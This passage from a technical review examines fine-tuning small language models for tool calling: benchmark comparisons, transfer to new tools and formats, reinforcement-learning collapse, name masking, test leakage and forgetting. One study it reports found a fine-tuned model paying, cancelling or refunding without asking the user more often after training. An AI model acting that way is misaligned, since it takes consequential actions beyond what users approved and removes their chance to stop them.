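But format can't explain everything, because ToolLLaMA-7B was also trained on ToolBench. It has 20 times as many parameters as OPT-350M, yet it passes less than half as many requests in the new comparison. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT judged the written solutions without requiring the APIs to be run, so a solution could pass by looking right. The small model also did as well on requests that combine several tools (78%) as on single-tool ones (77%), which is surprising for a model so small. Jhandi and colleagues warn that they optimised the model for ToolBench's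 criteria and that it may not do well elsewhere.

*BioTool* (2026) compares fine-tuned open models with more current general models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, on biomedical databases. Fine-tuning greatly reduced failed calls in the open models. The general models differed widely. GPT-5.1 had failed calls with extra arguments on 34.9% of the test and with wrong values on 28.9%, compared with 4.0% and 8.2% for Claude 4.5. Comparing a tuned model with GPT-5.1 alone would therefore exaggerate the tuned model's advantage. Extra arguments may also partly reflect the dataset's conventions, which only a tuned model has seen.

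The comparison is fairer when the general model also gets examples. In Yu and colleagues' tests of argument filling, an 8B model trained separately for each benchmark averaged 62%, while frontier models given three examples averaged 60%. A small tuned model can therefore match much larger general ones on tasks close to its training data, but the evidence doesn't support a 50-point lead.

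## Whether the gains carry over to new tools and formats

A developer who fine-tunes a model on today's tools will probably want to add others later. Whether the gains carry over depends on how the new situation differs from the training data. It can differ in at least four ways, and many tests combine several of them:

| What is new | Example for a model trained on `get_weather` |
|---|---|
| Requests | A question about the weather in Bergen, worded unlike any in training |
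| Tools | `get_tide_times`, which the model first sees in the prompt |
| Output format | A prompt that asks for a Python-style call instead of JSON |
| Language or domain | A question in Japanese, or a set of banking tools |

New requests are the smallest change from the training data, but accuracy varies even on these. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a model with 500 million parameters, trained on tool calls from three sources. Its calls matched the reference exactly on 59.0% of test examples from one source, 37.3% from another and 5.3% from the third, which requires several calls per request.

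### From a familiar office to an unfamiliar shop

The October 2026 study *Small agents should know what their tools do* tested one fine-tuned model in settings increasingly different from its training data. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 21,000 examples, a mix of public tool-calling data and tasks in a simulated office with 18 tools for email, contacts, a calendar and a to-do list.

| Test | Before | After |
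|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of office task | 52.6% | 99.2% |
| Office tasks with distractor tools, about half of them of new kinds | 51.7% | 81.5% |
| Online shopping with 17 unseen tools | 74.4% | 82.6% |

The middle row overstates how adaptable the model was. On the familiar kinds of task in that test, success rose from 46% to 99%, but on the new kinds it rose only from 57% to 60%. For example, when two contacts had the same name, the model never asked which one the user meant, before or after training.

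Training improved the model's shopping results but also made it act without confirmation more often. It paid, cancelled or refunded without asking 24 times in 547 tasks, up from 7 before training, even though it had learned in the office tasks to ask before deleting an event or sending an email. The researchers suggest that it had tied the habit of asking to particular tool names. Renaming a third of the office tools during training and describing each tool's effects lowered the count only to 19.

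An earlier version of the training data caused a larger failure because its public examples contained many stock refusals, which taught the model not to call tools. The model's accuracy on BFCL's curated requests fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, although it still completed 99.4% of familiar office tasks. Filtering out the refusals brought BFCL accuracy back to 84.8%.

### Real services from 40 countries

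Zhang and Zhu (2026) tested a much wider range of tools in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*. Their dataset has 3,571 working web APIs from 40 countries and 17,540 tasks in 29 languages, with about 70% of the tasks in English. They split the data by API, so many of the 1,750 test tasks use APIs that are not in the training set.

The study tested 24 models zero-shot, none newer than early 2025. The table gives F1 scores for some of them. Asterisks mark tool-specialised models, and the last column shows how often the whole reply had the required format.

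| Model | Tool choice | Tool and arguments | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 81.6% | 99.8% |
| Watt-tool-8B* | 88.3% | 74.3% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 75.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 82.5% | 70.7% | 99.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.2% | 71.8% | 97.1% |
| ToolACE-8B* | 69.9% | 57.2% | 4.6% |
| Hammer2.1-7B* | 64.4% | 32.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.2% | 42.7% | 96.7% |
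| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.8% | 42.9% | 98.2% |
| Functionary-v3.1* | 38.3% | 35.0% | 54.2% |

Models specialised for tool use did not always do well. Watt-tool-8B chose tools better than any other open model, but Functionary came last of all 24 models. Hammer2.1-7B often left out arguments, and these omissions made up 64% of its argument errors. Yet *GenesisFunc* lists the same model at 88.4% on BFCL's curated requests, about level with Qwen3-8B.

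The format scores of Watt-tool and ToolACE are misleadingly low because the test requires written reasoning with each call, and these two models output only the call.

Some zero-shot scores also seem to depend on more than the models' ability. Qwen2.5-72B was slightly worse at choosing tools than Qwen2.5-7B, and in 44% of its selection errors it invented a tool. That is surprising for such a large model, so the prompt may have been a poor fit for the general Qwen models.

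Zhang and Zhu then fine-tuned six models with LoRA:

| Model | Tool choice, before and after | Tool and arguments, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.2%, 97.8% | 42.7%, 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 67.2%, 97.7% | 53.8%, 90.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.5%, 97.5% | 41.3%, 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 48.8%, 97.6% | 38.4%, 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 25.3%, 76.5% | 19.6%, 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 3.3%, 56.4% | 2.2%, 45.9% |

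The four Qwen models scored within a point of each other after fine-tuning, despite their different sizes and starting scores, so much of what they learned was probably the dataset's own conventions. Even the 3B model beat GPT-4o by eight points, although GPT-4o had helped write the requests and the reference answers.

The gains were much smaller on three outside benchmarks: NexusRaven, Seal-Tools and Tool-Alpaca. For the four Qwen models, precision on tools and arguments rose by 11 points on average, compared with 46 points on the home test. Individual gains on the outside benchmarks ranged from 3 to 20 points. The outside scores started at about 52%, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Precision does not penalise missing calls, so these figures may leave out some failures.

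The gains carried over better to new languages. On non-English requests, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score rose from 54% to 80% after training only on the English examples, and to 89% after training on all languages. About three quarters of the gain carried over from English. The English set was about 30% smaller than the full set, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

### When the output format changes

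Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, separated the effect of new tools from that of new formats. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 300 of BFCL's multi-turn conversations and tested it on the rest, then on ACEBench, which has different tools. They ran ACEBench twice, once in Qwen's usual notation and once in ACEBench's own.

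| Training | BFCL multi-turn | New tools, familiar format | New tools, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 31.6% | 26.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.8% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 17.3% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Alternating, with correct solutions | 20.0% | 21.6% | 8.8% |
| Alternating, with solutions and written reflections | 25.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% |

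Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's BFCL score almost fivefold, but the model then failed every ACEBench task in a new format. It scored 24.1% with the same tools in the format it was trained on, so it could call unfamiliar tools to some extent, but only in that format.

Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect. The trained model failed completely in its usual format but scored almost as well as the original model in the new format. It could evidently still call tools, but no longer in its usual format.

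Hao and colleagues traced this collapse to the special tokens that open a tool call, close it and end the model's turn. Training made some of these tokens too probable. At first, stray tokens appeared in ordinary replies. Later, most replies contained only the token that opens a call, followed by the one that ends the turn. ACEBench's format doesn't rely on the same call tokens, which would explain why the model still worked there.

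The researchers blame a lack of guidance about structure. The model earned a positive reward only if it completed a whole conversation, and its initial success rate was only 3.5%, so it had few successful attempts to learn the correct structure from.

Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training gave better results. When every attempt at a request failed, the model was trained on the correct solution. In the most successful version for this model, it was also trained on written reflections about what had gone wrong.

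Ordinary GRPO doesn't always cause collapse. It lowered Qwen3-1.7B's multi-turn score from 12.5% to 1.5% here, but more than doubled the same model's score in the earlier study of recovery practice. Supervised training beforehand prevented collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B but not in Qwen3-1.7B, which still ended at 0%.

No form of training improved Qwen2.5-1.5B's results on ACEBench in either format. Both models in this study are very small and had little training data, so the results may not apply to larger models. Most of the frontier models in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* handled the switch from JSON to code well, perhaps because their general training included many formats.

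### Why other studies find better transfer

Two other studies report clear gains on outside benchmarks. This table shows how scores changed, in percentage points, after supervised fine-tuning. The scores measure different things, so the changes can be compared only within each row.

| Study | Familiar test | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, 1.5B model | +13 | −8 in the familiar format, −26 in a new one |
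| *Small agents should know what their tools do*, 4B | +47 | +8 on shopping |
| Zhang and Zhu, average of four Qwen models | +46 | +11 on three benchmarks |
| *GenesisFunc*, 8B | +5 on BFCL | +9 on API-Bank, +8 on ACEBench |
| *FinToolSyn*, 8B | +8 on finance | +4 on BFCL, 0 on τ-bench |

*GenesisFunc* is the only paper with larger gains on the outside tests. One reason is that Qwen3-8B already scored 83% on BFCL, which left less room to improve. But the training data were also varied, with about five generated conversations for each of 1,000 tools. The software records the situations it has already used and prompts for new ones, and removing that step clearly lowered accuracy. Increasing the number of conversations per tool from one to five helped a lot, but increasing it further to ten added little.

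*FinToolSyn* shows that the way developers write training requests also matters. Many datasets start from a tool and generate a question for it, such as a request for the price of Apple shares that already includes the ticker AAPL. *FinToolSyn* starts from a user's need, such as a worry about a portfolio after some news, and then creates suitable tools. The researchers compared both approaches on Qwen3-8B:

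| Training data | Requests that need a call | Requests that don't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 52.8% |
| Tool first, then question | 64.0% | 15.0% |
| Need first, then tools | 65.8% | 44.0% |

The model learned to make calls about equally well with both methods. But after training on questions that were all written to fit a tool, it largely stopped recognising requests that needed no call. Training on the need-first data also lowered its score on recognising these requests, though by much less.

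The clearest evidence that varied training data helps comes from Greenstein and colleagues. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B on about 1,800 examples each from their own varied dataset and two established ones, ToolACE and APIGen. They then tested each model on data it hadn't seen. On APIGen's examples, the model trained on varied data scored 73.2%, compared with 69.0% for the ToolACE model. On ToolACE's examples, it scored 67.0%, compared with 63.2% for the APIGen model. Its lead on BFCL was larger, at about 7 points.

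The gain over the original Llama model, from 38.3% to 85.2% on BFCL's curated items, is less trustworthy. *GenesisFunc* lists the original model at 84.0% on the curated requests that need a call, though the 38.3% also covers items that need none. Most of the apparent gain from fine-tuning may therefore come from a set-up that suited the original model badly.

Two differences probably explain why Hao and colleagues found much worse transfer than the other studies. They used only 300 conversations from a single benchmark, while the more successful studies used far more varied material. Their hardest test also changed the output format, while the studies with good transfer mainly changed the tools or the domain. When Hao and colleagues kept the format the same, the loss shrank from 26 points to under 8.

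Variety in the training data isn't always enough. Hao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on ToolACE data, which come from a collection of more than 26,000 tools, and its score on BFCL's conversations fell from 12.5% to 8.8%. The training data may have to include the kinds of change the model will face in use. In the earlier robustness study, for example, training on misleading tool names helped most with misleading names.

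### Hiding the names of tools

A model can also transfer badly because it has learned to rely on names. If `fetch_data` reads a database in the training data, the model may choose a tool of that name later, even when its description specifies something else. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, addressed this with function masking, which replaces the names of tools and arguments with random strings during training. The weather tool might become:

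```json
{
  "name": "xk4Tq",
  "description": "Weather forecast for a city.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "p7": {"type": "string", "description": "City to look up."},
      "m2": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["p7", "m2"]
  }
}
```

The correct answer changes to match:

```json
{"name": "xk4Tq", "arguments": {"p7": "Oslo", "m2": "celsius"}}
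```

Masking replaces the ordinary names with strings that differ from one example to the next, so memorising them doesn't help and the model has to find the right tool from its description. This works only if somebody writes any missing descriptions, such as the one for `city`, which the original Oslo schema omits because the name was clear enough. The tools have their ordinary names again when the trained model is in use.

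Lin and colleagues tested the idea by masking the names in Seal-Tools. This sharply lowered the score of xLAM-1B, a tool-specialised model trained without masking, but lowered their own model's score much less. They also varied the share of masked examples when training a 1.5B model on Seal-Tools. More masking slowed learning on Seal-Tools but improved results on API-Bank, as expected if masking discourages memorisation.

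These results are from 2024, when the performance of tool-specialised models varied widely between tests. For example, xLAM-7B beat two rivals on BFCL but scored 57.5% on NexusRaven, where the rivals scored 68.4% and 75.1%. A DeepSeek-Coder model trained with Lin and colleagues' method averaged 74.9% over five tests, against 67.7% for xLAM-7B, which also started from DeepSeek-Coder. Masking may not explain the whole difference, because Lin and colleagues' training data also included 7,500 extra examples with no suitable tool. Hammer2.1-7B's poor result on the international test shows that a model from this family can still fail on unfamiliar material.

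### Familiar tools and leaked test items

*GenesisFunc* takes all 1,000 of its training tools from BFCL's evaluation set, so its BFCL score does not measure performance on new tools. The paper discloses this and treats only API-Bank and ACEBench as outside tests. But a leaderboard score alone doesn't show which tools a model was trained on.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes training on a benchmark's own test examples from optimising for the benchmark without seeing those examples. *GenesisFunc* is closer to the second, because it generates new conversations about BFCL's tools.

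One of its experiments suggests how much it helps to train on the same tools that appear in the test. Adding ACEBench's tools to the training set raised the model's ACEBench score from 78.6% to 81.9% and changed its BFCL and API-Bank scores by less than a point. The original model had scored 70.8% on ACEBench, so about 8 of the 11 points gained did not depend on having seen the test's tools.

*Magnet* (2025) reports a similar check for a model trained partly on the functions behind BFCL's multi-turn tests. Only 0.3% of the function sequences in the tests' basic conversations also appeared in the training data. The model averaged 37.5% on the multi-turn part, but 20.5% when trained without the data based on StableToolBench's more general tools. The general tools therefore contributed a lot, although removing their data also made the training set smaller. Training without BFCL's functions instead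 would show more directly how much those functions helped.

Leaked test items can inflate scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), adding three copies of the test items from six reasoning benchmarks to the training data raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score by 10.8 points compared with training on clean data. The effect on tool-calling tests could be different, but a gain that large would exceed most differences between good models on BFCL's single requests.

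*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also found that some base models could write out complete test items that were not in the prompt. It recommends recomputing each score with every leaked item marked wrong. That would not correct for training on a benchmark's tools alone, because no test items would have leaked.

### A tool catalogue stored in the weights

Function masking makes a model depend on the descriptions in its prompt. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) instead removed the descriptions. They used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by compressing the original weights, to teach two small models a fixed catalogue of 23 tools for managing industrial equipment.

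The training set had about 1,700 examples, including facts about the tools and plans for using them. The test had 30 new requests that needed the same tools. These are F1 scores for choosing the right tools:

| Model | Catalogue in the prompt? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, untrained | Yes | 0.47 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, untrained | No | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, fine-tuned | No | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | No | 0.61 |

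Leaving out the catalogue shortened the prompt from about 2,400 tokens to 128. But the study doesn't include a fine-tuned model that was also given the catalogue, so we can't tell whether storing the tools in the weights works better than listing them. The fine-tuned models had also been trained to write plans in the required format, which seems to have mattered more than training on facts about the tools. In a separate comparison, training on plans alone produced plans that another language model rated 3.90 out of 5, while training on tool facts alone produced plans rated 2.59.

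A model whose tool catalogue is stored only in its weights needs more training when the catalogue changes. Otherwise it has no information about new tools and will presumably keep using the old name of a renamed argument. With ordinary prompts, a developer can add a tool by writing a description. Stored names can cause errors even when the prompt lists the current tools, as when Lynx called APIs from its training data. Storing the catalogue in the weights therefore makes most sense for tools that rarely change.

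### What the model forgets

Shemla and colleagues also gave the models 100 general multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, logic and everyday reasoning. Gemma's score fell from 84% to 67% after fine-tuning, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 75% to 46%. Gemma got 21 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before fine-tuning, and 4 right that it had missed. A version of Gemma with a smaller adapter scored 69%, but a difference of two questions could easily be chance.

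*FinToolSyn* found almost no loss of general ability. After fine-tuning on 100,000 financial examples, its models stayed within two points of their original scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. *GenesisFunc* also reports that its models kept their general abilities.

The type of training data is a more likely cause of the difference between *FinToolSyn* and the catalogue study than the amount of training. *FinToolSyn* trained its models on varied conversations, while the catalogue study used much narrower material, mostly plans in a rigid format. The amount of training can't explain the difference, because both used LoRA-type training with the same learning rate, and *FinToolSyn* used about 30 times as many examples, even counting repeats.

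Some of the apparent forgetting may also be reversible. The mathematical proof model described earlier regained much of its tool calling on single requests after brief retraining. Qwen3-4B's score on logic questions fell from 75% to 25%, about what guessing among four options would give. It may have stopped answering such questions properly without losing the underlying knowledge.

General tests can also miss losses in tool use itself. *FinToolSyn*'s 14B model kept its scores in mathematics and coding after fine-tuning, but it made needless calls more often. Its score in native mode on financial requests that it should have answered directly fell from 77% to 46%.
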